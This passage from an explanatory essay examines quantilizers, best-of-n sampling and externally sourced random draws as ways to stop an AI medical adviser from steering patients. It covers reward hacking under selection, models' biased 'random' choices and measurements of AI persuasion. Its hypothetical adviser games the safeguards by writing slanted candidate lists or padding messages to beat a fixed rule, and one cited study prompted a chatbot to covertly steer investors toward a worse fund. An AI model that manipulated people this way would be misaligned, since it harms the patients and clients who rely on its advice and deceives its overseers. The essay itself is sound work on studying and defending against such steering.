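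To get something better, the designers can take 1/*q* samples and keep the best, which means ten samples when *q* is 0.1. But the best samples are also unusual, and the designers trusted the model because its usual output is safe. An unusual sample might imitate an expert more capable than any living person, or a deceptive AI posing as an expert. On this argument, a quantilizer is more dangerous than its generator to the extent that it is more powerful. Each halving of *q* also doubles the number of samples, and Jermyn suspects that a bigger model would be a better use of the computing power.

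Prompting can weaken the guarantee before any ranking takes place. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (RyanCarey, 2021) suggests treating a language model as a quantilizer whose *q* equals the likelihood that a human would write the prompt. Few people write "you are an adviser who has read every trial of knee surgery", so the model's continuation comes from a tiny fraction of human text. A quantilizer can make a bad message up to 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the guarantee is very weak when *q* is tiny.

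One reply to Jermyn's essay says that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that aren't generative models, when the training data are safe and mild filtering is enough, and were never meant to make generative models safer. The commenter worries more about training data that are already unsafe, and suggests that training a second model on the filtered output might avoid the extra cost. Another reply points out that the guarantee no longer holds if the gap between an action's score and its real value has no upper limit. Jermyn agreed, and doubted that useful limits exist.

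An adviser is in a better position on that last point, at least for steering, because with a reference point of 0.50 no message can shift the chance of surgery by more than 0.50. The harm from an operation that should not have happened has no such limit.

Jermyn's argument is most damaging for tasks beyond human ability, such as the essay's example of solving quantum chemistry problems. A knee patient mostly needs what a good clinician would say, and one draw from a good base distribution may supply it. A hospital can therefore accept the argument and still choose messages at random, though it then has less reason to rank them and more reason to examine where they come from.

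### Optimization before the draw

The adviser normally writes its own candidates, so it can steer by deciding what goes on the list. Suppose an adviser rewarded for surgery writes 20 messages that are all true and all different in meaning, with the chances of surgery they lead to spread evenly between 0.51 and 0.69. Drawing uniformly gives an average chance of 0.60, or 100 extra operations per 1,000 patients. Grouping near-copies doesn't help, because there are none. Berriaud and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for news feeds, where an attacker can get around their ceiling by writing dissimilar posts.

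Even if the adviser must write ten candidates for each option, it can write strong messages for one and weak messages for the other. If the ten for surgery average 0.65 and the ten for physiotherapy average 0.45, the draw averages 0.55. It is safer to have a separate model write the candidates, one that has never received a reward for patients' decisions. The hospital can also compare the full set of candidates with a list that another model or a clinician wrote for the same question.

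Training can shift the whole base distribution without any such planning, even if nobody interferes with the draw or picks a message. Suppose the hospital starts with the uniform draw over the 20 messages and regularly retrains the adviser on the conversations that ended in surgery. A message with a 0.69 chance of leading to surgery appears in that data more often than one with a 0.31 chance, so the retrained adviser sends it more often. If each round multiplies a message's probability by its chance of leading to surgery and then rescales the total to 1, the average chance of surgery rises to 0.53 after one round, 0.60 after five and 0.64 after ten. By then the draw causes about 140 extra operations per 1,000 patients.

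These figures are calculated from a simple training rule, not measured. Real training could move faster or slower, and it could also create new messages more persuasive than any of the original 20. A commenter on Jermyn's essay described the same mechanism as a way to improve a model. The model is trained on its own outputs, so its typical reward gradually rises, and the reward needed to count as the top slice rises too. The commenter suggested this might be safer than asking directly for superhuman work. Jermyn was not reassured, because a gradual path can still lead from an ordinary human to a dangerous model.

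For an adviser, the drift also undermines any limit stated relative to the base distribution, because the limit shifts as that distribution does. The hospital can keep drawing from a frozen copy of the generator made before any training on patients' decisions. It would give up improvements learned from outcomes, but it could still update the facts and train on qualities of the text, such as clarity. If it trains on outcomes, it should regularly compare an average draw from the current model with one from the frozen copy.

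### Where the random number comes from

Asking the adviser to "pick one of these 20 at random" works badly, although it would be the simplest way to run the draw. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78% of the answers were 42. When they ruled out 42, 52% of the answers were 37. When the model was asked to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it returned A every time, although it could output the two probabilities correctly. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more varied, is not enough, because some target probabilities would have needed a temperature near 17 and the maximum available was 2.

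Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probability that openly available models give to each number instead of counting answers. In all 15 pairs of models that could be compared, the version trained to follow instructions spread its probability less evenly than the raw one. One small Google model, asked for a number from 1 to 30 and made to begin its reply with "Answer:", chose 17 with a probability that rounds to 1.000. If the knee messages were numbered from least to most favourable to surgery, an adviser that chose this way would send every patient the message at 0.63. Shuffling the list first would remove the tilt only if something other than the adviser did the shuffling.

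Newer and larger models have the same problem. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 probability distributions. Ten of the models failed on all 15 when tested with 1,000 separate requests per distribution. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) told models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not predict the choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C in 70% of 1,024 calls and server B in nearly all the rest. An attacker who noticed this pattern would succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% against a fair draw.

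The results also depend on details that should make no difference. Gu and colleagues found that reordering the options in the prompt changed which ones the model favoured, so whoever writes the list can influence the draw. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one model's choices of whole numbers from −10 to 10 were fairly even in English but collapsed in Chinese. Most models in that study produced nearly uniform four-digit PINs, but a hospital could not assume that such a model would also choose evenly among 20 messages about surgery.

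A model's statement that it chose at random is also weak evidence that it did. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) examined cases in which two models had to choose between options and described their choice as random. Most of the scores showed a consistent preference for a particular target.

Some methods correct bias in a model's random choices without using an outside source of randomness. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) showed that "random" strings written by six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, overuse some characters. Their method has the model write two strings and compares them position by position, recording a 1 where the first string's character comes later in the standard order of computer characters and a 0 otherwise. If the strings are independent and share the same bias, the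 bias largely cancels. The method came closest to the target distribution in 24 of 25 tests. It is reasonable for a model that is simply bad at producing random strings, but an adviser with a reason to prefer one message can choose both strings to produce that message.

Letting the model run code helps only if someone sets up the code properly. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini models wrote programs without a seed, the starting value for a random number generator, and that the system running the programs appeared to fix the seed, so the results repeated. The models did better when told to use the current time as the seed, though not all of them followed the instruction reliably. When the researchers supplied a random number, sufficiently large models converted it correctly into a choice. The difficulty is therefore in producing the number, which an ordinary computer can do.

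Even if models could randomize perfectly, the random number would need to come from outside the adviser, because an adviser that produces the number can also choose it. The hospital's own software should therefore draw the number, and only after storing the candidate messages, the groups and their probabilities. With 20 equally likely groups, a random number of 0.27 selects the sixth. An adviser that knew the number in advance could put its preferred message in the sixth group. Drawing the number last prevents this, but the hospital would need to take further steps to prove to a patient that it followed that order.

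## Choosing a selection rule

Once every message has a base probability, the designers can draw using those probabilities alone, or they can rank the messages and draw the higher-ranked ones more often. A selection rule sets how much the ranking may change the base probabilities. Rules range from ignoring the ranking, which leaves the base probabilities unchanged, to always sending the top-ranked message, which makes the adviser a maximizer. A maximizer whose ranking follows patients' decisions is the adviser that caused 190 extra operations per 1,000 patients.

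### The quantilizer and its bound

D(m) is the base probability of message m, and q is a fraction between 0 and 1. The designers sort the messages by score and work down from the top until the base probabilities add up to q. The quantilizer sends each message in that top slice with probability D(m)/q and never sends the others. A message that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability.

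The knee adviser has 20 messages with a base probability of 0.05 each. With q = 0.25, the top five each get a probability of 0.05/0.25, or 0.20. With q = 0.12, the top two get about 0.417 each and the third gets the remaining 0.167. Setting q to 1 gives the base distribution, and shrinking q towards 0 gives the maximizer.

This rule is interesting because it makes no message more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states and proves this as a short lemma. A message above the cut-off has probability exactly D(m)/q, and a message below it has probability 0. The message at the cut-off and those above it have a combined base probability of at least q, so if each got D(m)/q, the total would be at least 1. The message at the cut-off gets only the probability needed to bring the total to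 1, which is at most D(m)/q.

For any cost c(m) that is never negative, the expected cost under the quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected cost under the base distribution. The quantilizer's expected cost is the sum of each message's probability times its cost. Replacing each probability with D(m)/q cannot lower that sum, and the result is 1/q times the expected cost under the base distribution. The designers don't have to know what the cost is, which suits an adviser because nobody can list in advance all the ways a true message might mislead.

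Suppose c(m) is 1 for a message that seriously misleads and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then the chance of sending such a message. If 1% of base draws seriously mislead, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 sends a misleading message at most 10% of the time. The rate reaches 10% only if all the misleading messages rank in the top tenth, perhaps because whatever makes them misleading also makes them score well. If they are spread evenly through the ranking, the rate stays at 1%. With q = 0.01 the bound is 100%, so it gives no protection.

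A hospital can work backward from this to choose q. If 1% of base draws are misleading and the hospital will tolerate 3%, q must be at least one third. The hospital has to estimate the 1% by reviewing a sample of base draws, and estimating a small rate takes a large sample. If it finds no misleading messages among 300 draws, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%.

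### The most score for a given cap

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal, which MIRI summarizes as meaning that no strategy with this limit on harm can do better.

If a rule keeps the expected value of every possible non-negative cost within 1/q times its base level, it must send each message m with probability at most D(m)/q. Otherwise, a cost incurred only by a message that exceeds this cap would rise more than 1/q-fold in expectation. Under these caps, the quantilizer achieves the highest expected score by giving the top-scoring message as much probability as its cap allows, then the next, and so on until the probability runs out.

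The theorem is a good reason to use a quantilizer if the score measures how clear and useful a message is. But it is a reason for caution if the score measures how strongly a message pushes patients towards surgery, because the quantilizer then steers patients the most of all the rules with a given cap.

### Hidden benefits and unlimited harms

Carey examined when the guarantee holds if the cost can also be negative, meaning that some actions have benefits the designers left out of the score. In this framework, an action's true value is its score plus a hidden part, which lowers that value by at most k on average under the base distribution.

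If hidden harms can be arbitrarily large but hidden benefits have a ceiling, the quantilizer has the best guarantee of any rule. When that ceiling is zero, the quantilizer's true value is at least its average score minus k/q. If hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee always comes from one of the two extremes, either maximizing the score or drawing from the base distribution. If neither is limited, only drawing from the base distribution has any guarantee.

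The ceiling matters because large benefits can cancel out large harms in an average. Suppose that out of every hundred base messages, one takes a year of good health from each patient who reads it, another adds a year, and the rest have no effect. A hospital that measured the net hidden effect of base draws would find zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 might keep the harmful message and drop the beneficial one, and the average patient would then lose a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

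Steering meets the condition because it has both an upper and a lower limit, but the harm from a bad decision has neither. Most unnecessary knee operations leave the patient sore for a few months, but a few end in a serious infection or worse. If harm is never negative, expected harm is still at most 1/q times its base level. To use that bound, the hospital would have to know the base level, and a review of a few hundred messages will probably miss the rare one that causes most of the harm. A hospital can therefore promise much less about how badly its adviser misleads patients than about how often.

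Carey also trained quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score rewarded the wrong thing. In one, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forwards but was scored on how far it leaned. The quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of the human demonstrations, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. The trained systems only approximated true quantilizers, so this result doesn't contradict the theorem, but it is a reason to test any ranked draw against the unranked one before using it.

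### Ranking by influence and ranking by quality

Suppose the knee adviser ranks its messages by how likely each makes patients to choose surgery, and draws at random from the top quarter. The five messages in that quarter give probabilities of surgery from 0.61 to 0.69, with an average of 0.65. This quantilizer moves patients 15 points from the reference point, compared with 19 for the maximizer. Drawing from the top half (q = 0.5) moves them 10 points, and drawing from the top tenth (q = 0.1) moves them 18. Quantilizing on influence is a weak remedy because the knee messages differ by even steps, and the fifth most slanted is nearly as slanted as the first.

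If the designers rank the messages at all, they should therefore rank them by the quality of the text. If quality is unrelated to which treatment a message favours, the top quarter by quality is a random five of the 20. The expected average of those five is 0.50, but their actual average will typically be about 0.05 above or below that, and every patient who asks the question gets a message drawn from the same five.

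Quality may also correlate with influence, as it does when the score is patients' satisfaction. Even a clarity score can favour surgery if the case for it is simpler to explain. The cap holds for any score, so a draw from the top fraction q of these 20 messages can't steer by more than 0.20 × (1 − q). A hospital that wants to stay within 5 points regardless of what the score measures therefore needs a q of at least 0.75, which lets the ranking exclude at most 5 of the 20 messages.

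Ranking each side's messages separately can limit steering more than ranking them all together. Suppose reviewers label each message as leaning towards surgery or physiotherapy, and the draw uses the two best-scoring messages from each group of ten. In the worst case, these are the two strongest messages for surgery and the two weakest for physiotherapy, which average 0.58. Taking the top four regardless of side could give an average of 0.66. Reviewers have to judge only each message's direction, but a reviewer who mislabels messages can undo the benefit.

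### Best-of-n and its softer version

Developers more often use best-of-n, which draws n candidates from the base distribution and sends the one with the highest score. This method doesn't require listing all the messages or calculating their probabilities.

Best-of-n also limits the probability of sending a message m to at most n × D(m), because m must be among the n candidates to be sent. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula that shows how the multiplier depends on a message's rank. If u is the message's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, best-of-n multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1), at least when no single message has much probability. This multiplier reaches n only at the very top, whereas a quantilizer with q = 1/n multiplies the probability of every message in its slice by n.

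Researchers more often measure best-of-n by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base distribution, which averages, over the messages the rule sends, the logarithm of the factor by which the rule changed each message's probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, a formula that earlier papers had treated as exact. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For the knee adviser, the formula is nearly exact at n = 4 (0.636, against a true value of 0.634) but too high at n = 100 (3.62 against 2.96). A designer with a small admissible set who relies on the formula will therefore be cautious, because it overestimates the divergence.

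The divergence is a poor safety measure by itself because it is an average. Suppose a rule makes a plain draw 99% of the time and otherwise sends one favourite message whose base probability is one in a million. The favourite becomes about 10,000 times as likely as under a plain draw, yet the divergence is only about 0.08. The cap on the ratio is the better measure of protection against a rare and very bad message.

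Soft best-of-n generates n candidates as before, then draws one at random with probability proportional to e^(score/λ), where λ is a temperature. A low temperature gives ordinary best-of-n, and a high one gives the base distribution. The cap of n still applies, since the message must come from the n candidates. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues showed in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) that as n grows, the rule approaches the distribution with the highest average score for a given divergence. That distribution multiplies each base probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the total to 1. For scores between 0 and 1, the remaining gap is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. At a temperature of 1, ten candidates guarantee a gap below 0.03. At 0.1, the same guarantee would take about 200,000 candidates.

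The table applies these rules to the knee messages, with the chance of surgery as the score.

| Rule | Largest increase in any message's probability | Average chance of surgery | Extra operations per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw | none | 0.50 | 0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 2 times | 0.60 | 100 |
| Soft best-of-n, λ = 0.1, very many candidates | 3.7 times | 0.61 | 107 |
| Best-of-4 | 3.7 times | 0.62 | 120 |
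| Quantilizer, q = 0.25 | 4 times | 0.65 | 150 |
| Best-of-10 | 8 times | 0.66 | 163 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10 times | 0.68 | 180 |
| Always the top message | 20 times | 0.69 | 190 |

None of the ranked rules does well. Best-of-4 steers less than the quantilizer with nearly the same cap, as the optimality theorem predicts, but it still causes 120 extra operations. If the score contains influence, changing the score will help far more than changing the rule.

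*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), one of the first analyses of quantilizing, describes another weakness of soft selection. The paper studies agents that see a false reward in a few of the situations they can reach. In one example, a single action leads to a situation that shows its true reward of almost 1, while many actions lead to a corrupt situation that shows a reward of 1 but is worth nothing. An agent that picks softly among actions nearly always ends up in the corrupt situation because so many actions lead there. A quantilizer that picks among situations chooses each half the time. Near-copies of a message skew an adviser's choice in the same way, so a hospital that uses soft selection should group messages by meaning before applying the weights.

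### The point beyond which selection hurts

Even a score that tracks quality fairly well can fail at the top of the ranking, because the messages it overrates end up there. Suppose a message's true quality equals its position in the ranking, from 0 to 0.9, but the top tenth are slick, misleading messages worth 0. A plain draw has an average quality of 0.405. Best-of-2 raises this to 0.486 and best-of-3 to 0.492, but best-of-4 drops to 0.472 and best-of-10 to 0.285, well below the plain draw. The quantilizer peaks at 0.56, with q near 0.44, and falls to 0 at q = 0.1, where it draws only from the misleading messages.

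Khalaf and colleagues proved that under best-of-n, true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or reverses exactly once. If it rises and then falls, they call the turning point the hacking threshold. This threshold exists if higher scores go with higher true quality at the bottom of the ranking but lower true quality at the top. Because there is only one turn, designers can find it with a simple search, but they need true quality ratings for a sample of messages, which a hospital might get from a panel of clinicians.

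In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and purposely made the scores of the highest-scoring ones wrong. When only the top 5% had wrong scores, a well-chosen temperature gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with around 50 or more candidates. In another experiment, they trained small scoring models on preference labels, some deliberately noisy. For the models that disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best setting was to ignore the score and draw from the base distribution.

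Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, reached a similar result by a different method. They measured a scorer's average error over base draws, which is how developers usually train and test one, and proved that best-of-n gets worse once n passes a critical value. A scorer can have a small average error but large errors on the few messages that best-of-n favours. Their alternative accepts or rejects candidates with a penalty for raising any candidate's probability too much. As the number of candidates grows, its performance eventually stops improving but does not fall. On a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy held steady while that of best-of-n fell.

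A test on simulated robots gives the most detailed figures for soft selection. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…*, had a robot model propose up to 75 short sequences of movements at each step, which a simulator scored for safety and progress. They gave the simulator one of three faults: noise in the predicted positions of objects, an arm that responded too weakly, or an arm that responded too strongly. Over 60 tasks, increasing the candidates from one to 75 raised the share completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% with a faulty simulator, and to 49.8% with a perfect one.

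With 75 candidates, they compared always taking the top score with the best soft settings:

| Fault in the simulator | Safe completion, top score | Safe completion, soft selection | Violations, top score | Violations, soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noisy positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

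Khattar and colleagues call this a modest mitigation, which seems right. Each figure comes from 600 attempts, so a completion rate could be off by about three points. Each fault also needed a different temperature, so a designer who doesn't know how the score is wrong wouldn't know which temperature to use.

They also tried discarding every candidate that the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe and then picking the best of the rest. With noisy positions, the number of unsafe choices still rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. A hospital that uses one model both to filter out misleading messages and to rank the rest should expect the same pattern, since a larger pool contains more misleading messages that the model misses. It should use different models for the two jobs, preferably with different weaknesses.

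### Is a quantilizer an optimizer in disguise?

One objection to quantilizers, raised on an AI safety forum, is that in practice they are equivalent to perfect optimizers with limited output. A quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 would correspond to an optimizer limited to choosing ten bits, because ten bits distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

If an optimizer can describe its best strategy in ten bits, a base distribution that favours short descriptions gives that strategy a probability of roughly 1/1,024. A quantilizer with q set to about that value then does at least as well. Conversely, if strategies are listed in a fixed pseudo-random order, one of the first thousand or so will probably be in the top 1,024th, and an optimizer can give that strategy's position in about ten bits. Few safety researchers would trust a powerful optimizer merely because its output was short, so according to the objection,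 they shouldn't trust a quantilizer either.

The objection is partly right for the knee adviser. A q of 0.25 corresponds to two bits of selection, enough to pick the best of four random messages. Best-of-4 averages 0.62, the quantilizer 0.65, and a full maximizer 0.69, so two bits are enough to produce most of the steering when the score is influence.

The equivalence concerns only the score, however, and the case for quantilizers rests on harms that the score doesn't measure. An optimizer working from a fixed list sends the same message every time, so if that message has a hidden flaw, every patient receives it, whereas a quantilizer sends it to at most one patient in five. The equivalence also holds only up to a constant number of extra bits. That constant is negligible when the space of strategies is vast, but in the knee example, choosing freely among all 20 messages takes only 4.3 bits,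 so a constant of even three or four would cover nearly the whole difference between a plain draw and a maximizer. Finally, the step that relies on short descriptions assumes that the base distribution contains strategies such as writing and running a program, which a set of 20 reviewed paragraphs about knees does not.

So the objection is serious for a system that can take almost any action, but much weaker for one that picks from a short list of checked texts. It does show that q alone does not measure safety, because the same two bits would have very little effect in a set whose messages ranged from 0.47 to 0.53.

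### A fixed rule instead of a draw

The hospital could avoid random numbers by always sending, say, the shortest admissible message. Anyone with the list of admissible messages could then check that the adviser had followed the rule. Every patient with the same question would get the same answer, and the adviser could not keep redrawing to get a particular message.

For an individual patient, a fixed rule need not be worse than a random draw. If a message's length is unrelated to which treatment it favours, the shortest message pushes by 0.10 on average, the same as a random one. Over many patients the two differ greatly, because the fixed rule pushes everyone in the same direction. It would typically cause or prevent about 100 operations per 1,000 patients, and nobody would know which without measuring it. If each patient's message were drawn independently and uniformly at random, the expected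 number of operations per 1,000 patients would typically be within about four of 500.

I would not count on errors cancelling over many questions, with the shortest message favouring surgery for one condition and physiotherapy for another. "The surgeon repairs the tear" is shorter than any fair description of a three-month exercise programme, and in many other choices between a procedure and a change of habits, the procedure probably also takes fewer words to describe.

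A fixed rule is also easy to exploit. An adviser rewarded for surgery could make the message at 0.69 the shortest by adding a harmless clause to every other message. All 20 would still be true, but the hospital would be back to 190 extra operations. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the general point with Quicksort, a sorting method that is fast on most lists but slow on a few. Shuffling the lists first helps a great deal if someone may have arranged them to cause trouble, but achieves nothing if they already arrive in random order. In their model, with at most 0.1% of situations corrupt and plenty of high-reward ones to choose from, a quantilizing agent loses at most about 6% of the possible reward in the long run, while an ordinary agent can lose nearly all of it.

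A fixed message is still the better choice when the hospital has the resources to test it. For each of the few questions that thousands of patients ask every year, clinicians could write one answer, measure how patients decide after reading it, and revise it until the result is close to the reference point. Every patient would then get a push of about 0.01 instead of 0.10. The random draw is for the many other questions, where nobody will run that study and the adviser has to write its own candidates.

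## Measuring the steering that remains

A random draw stops an adviser from picking the message that moves listeners most, but it does not remove any overall bias in the admissible set. An evaluator therefore has to measure both the set effect and the selection effect. The set effect is the average steering caused by a random draw. The selection effect is the extra steering the adviser gains by picking a particular message instead of drawing at random.

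### Splitting the total

Let r be the reference point, b the average chance of surgery when messages come straight from the base distribution, and a the average chance under the rule the adviser follows. The set effect is b − r and the selection effect is a − b. They add up to the total steering, a − r.

In the earlier example, a filter rejected eight physiotherapy messages and left twelve that average 0.58. An adviser that sends the message most favourable to surgery steers by 19 points. The filtering accounts for 8 of those points and the choice of message for the other 11. Drawing uniformly at random from the twelve removes only the 11, so 80 of the 190 extra operations per 1,000 patients remain.

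The further the boundary favours surgery, the less a draw can remove:

| Messages left in the set, all from the surgery end | Set effect | Selection effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (no tilt) | 0 points | 19 points |
| 15 | 5 points | 14 points |
| 12 | 8 points | 11 points |
| 4 | 16 points | 3 points |
| 2 | 18 points | 1 point |

The two effects can also partly cancel. Suppose the adviser with the twelve messages wants patients to choose physiotherapy, so it sends the message at 0.47. The selection effect is 11 points towards physiotherapy and the set effect is 8 points towards surgery, so the message steers patients only 3 points towards physiotherapy. An auditor who measured only the total might call this adviser fair. If the hospital then introduced a random draw, the selection effect would disappear and steering would rise to 8 points, towards surgery.

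The split between the selection effect and the set effect depends on the base distribution, so the evaluator has to specify that distribution first. If the message at 0.69 appears in ten wordings and the draw treats each wording as a separate message, the average is 0.56, and 6 points move from the selection effect to the set effect even though the content available to patients is the same. An evaluator who uses the current model as the baseline, instead of a frozen copy, will also count any training drift as part of the set effect.

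### What picking the most persuasive reply added

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, came closest to measuring a selection effect. British adults rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a language model instructed to persuade them of it. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o, called a reward model, on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. In later experiments, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies at each turn, or 20 in the last experiment, and participants saw the one with the highest predicted effect. Other participants talked with the same models without selection, so each reply they read was a single draw.

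For two open-source models from Meta, selection added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3. For models that their developers had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, it added 0.63 points to an average effect of 9.8. The July 2025 preprint and the manuscript of the article that *Science* published that December give the same gains. The supplement to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, as the manuscript is titled, breaks them down by model:

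| Model | Effect of single draws | Effect with selection | Share already present in single draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 5.9 points | 9.0 points | 66% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 7.6 points | 9.8 points | 78% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.6 points | 8.9 points | 97% |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 points | 9.7 points | 94% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 points | 11.8 points | 89% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.8 points | 12.7 points | 92% |

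The two Llama models chose among 12 candidates and the others among 20. Selection made Llama3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Even so, a single draw without selection had two-thirds of that effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that selection added less for the developers' models because those models' candidate answers were more alike, so the reward model had less to choose between. If so, the similarity among a trained assistant's answers, which makes it a poor base distribution, also limits what an adviser can gain by picking among them.

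The researchers also think their result for the open-source models is probably a lower bound. Before each conversation they assigned the model one of eight prompts, most of them describing a strategy such as giving facts or telling stories. All the candidate replies followed that prompt, so the reward model could not choose between strategies, which differed a good deal in how well they persuaded people. The prompt to give facts and evidence persuaded people by 2.29 points more than a plain instruction to be persuasive. "Deep canvassing", in which the model first draws out the person's own views, persuaded them by 1.53 points less than the plain instruction. That 3.8-point difference between the two strategies is larger than the average gain from selecting replies. An adviser's admissible set would normally mix messages of different kinds, so selecting from it could increase persuasion by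 more than this experiment found.

Selection can also depend on who is reading. When the open-source models used the reward model, information about the participant, such as age, party and initial opinion, added about another 0.9 points.

None of this tests the proposal to draw messages at random from an admissible set. The models were told to persuade, so even a single draw was an attempt at persuasion. Nothing filtered the replies either, so the 5.9 points for Llama3.1-8B do not measure the effect of an admissible set. The control group talked about a non-political subject such as cats or office work, so the study measured movement relative to no information, not relative to a reference point.

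Selecting replies with the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims from the open-source models by 2.2 percentage points, so a truth filter would have blocked some of the selected replies. The filter might not have removed much of the gain in persuasion, however, because across the study's conditions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims.

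The study shows that a random draw gives little protection if the generator's messages already favor one side. Without an instruction to favor a side, an adviser's single draws might average close to the reference point, and selection would then account for most of its steering.

The experiment also suggests that the knee example overstates the effect of selection. Picking the most favourable of 12 random draws from the 20 messages would give a chance of surgery of 0.67, a selection effect of 17 points. Hackenburg and colleagues measured effects of between 0.3 and 3 points for the models in the table. The figures are not strictly comparable, because their scale records strength of agreement, and their reward model was an imperfect predictor. Still, real messages about one question probably differ less in their effect than the ones in the example. If a 2-point effect carried over to decisions,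 it would mean 20 extra operations per 1,000 patients, which is well worth detecting.

The researchers also trained the open-source models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This added 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from zero, so training drift may be slower in practice than the simple rule for the knee adviser implied.

### Steering when one answer is right

No one can be certain which treatment a particular knee patient should choose, so a measured shift in the patient's choice doesn't show whether the patient chose badly. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) designed a choice with a right answer. Participants in their online experiment decided how much of an income of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider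 A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value, while Provider B took 6 units and 3%.

An investment of x units per period pays out in proportion to (x − 2) × 0.91 with provider A and (x − 6) × 0.97 with provider B. The index multiplies both by the same factor, so the market doesn't affect which provider pays more. For a person investing 45 units, the values are 39.1 with A and 37.8 with B, so A pays more. For a person investing 100 units, they are 89.2 and 91.2, so B pays more. B becomes the better provider between 66 and 67 units. Participants had fixed their investment before they saw the fees, so the researchers knew which provider was better for each of them.

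A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then advised them. For each participant, the researchers picked at random which provider it would promote. They prompted it to steer subtly towards that provider when the participant asked for a recommendation or seemed undecided, and never to mention this commitment. In a separate check with a neutral request, the same model identified the better provider in 99% of 1,000 cases, so confusion about the fees cannot explain much of its bad advice.

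Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better provider. With advice, the shares were:

| Who gave the advice | Promoting the better provider | Promoting the worse provider | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Lay people paid by commission | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
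| Financial advisers paid by commission | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |

The chatbot also steered competent investors. Among those for whom B was better, 87.7% chose B unaided, but only 48.4% chose it after the neutrally presented chatbot promoted A.

Participants who used the bank's chatbot knew that the bank could profit from their choice, but this made no measurable difference. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. When the chatbot promoted the worse provider, the bank label raised the share of good choices by 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4, so the true benefit could be as large as 8 or 9 points.

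Greubel and colleagues compare their results with no advice. That is the wrong baseline for measuring steering, because a balanced account of the fees would presumably also have helped people choose well, and no group in the experiment read one. If such an account had led 80% of people to choose the better provider, the neutral chatbot would have steered by 7 points in one direction and 46 in the other, instead of the 24 and 29 points measured against no advice.

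An evaluator can measure the gap between the two kinds of promotion without a reference point. For a knee adviser that chooses freely among the 20 messages, the gap between favouring surgery and favouring physiotherapy is 38 points. Once a random draw is in place, the evaluator can instruct the adviser to favour each treatment in turn and compare patients' decisions. If the safeguard works, the gap should vanish, because the instruction no longer affects which message patients receive. If a gap remains, the adviser is steering by some other route, most likely through the candidates it writes. The comparison won't detect a bias present under both instructions, such as a filter that rejects small physiotherapy studies.

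Complaints would be a poor substitute for such tests. Participants rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot at 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues propose that unusually low satisfaction could trigger an audit, but if a hospital's adviser always leaned the same way, the hospital would have no higher score for comparison.

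### A test for an evaluator

Measuring both effects takes three groups of listeners, assigned at random, who all face the same decision:

1. Balanced account. These listeners read a full account of both options, and the share who choose surgery estimates the reference point.
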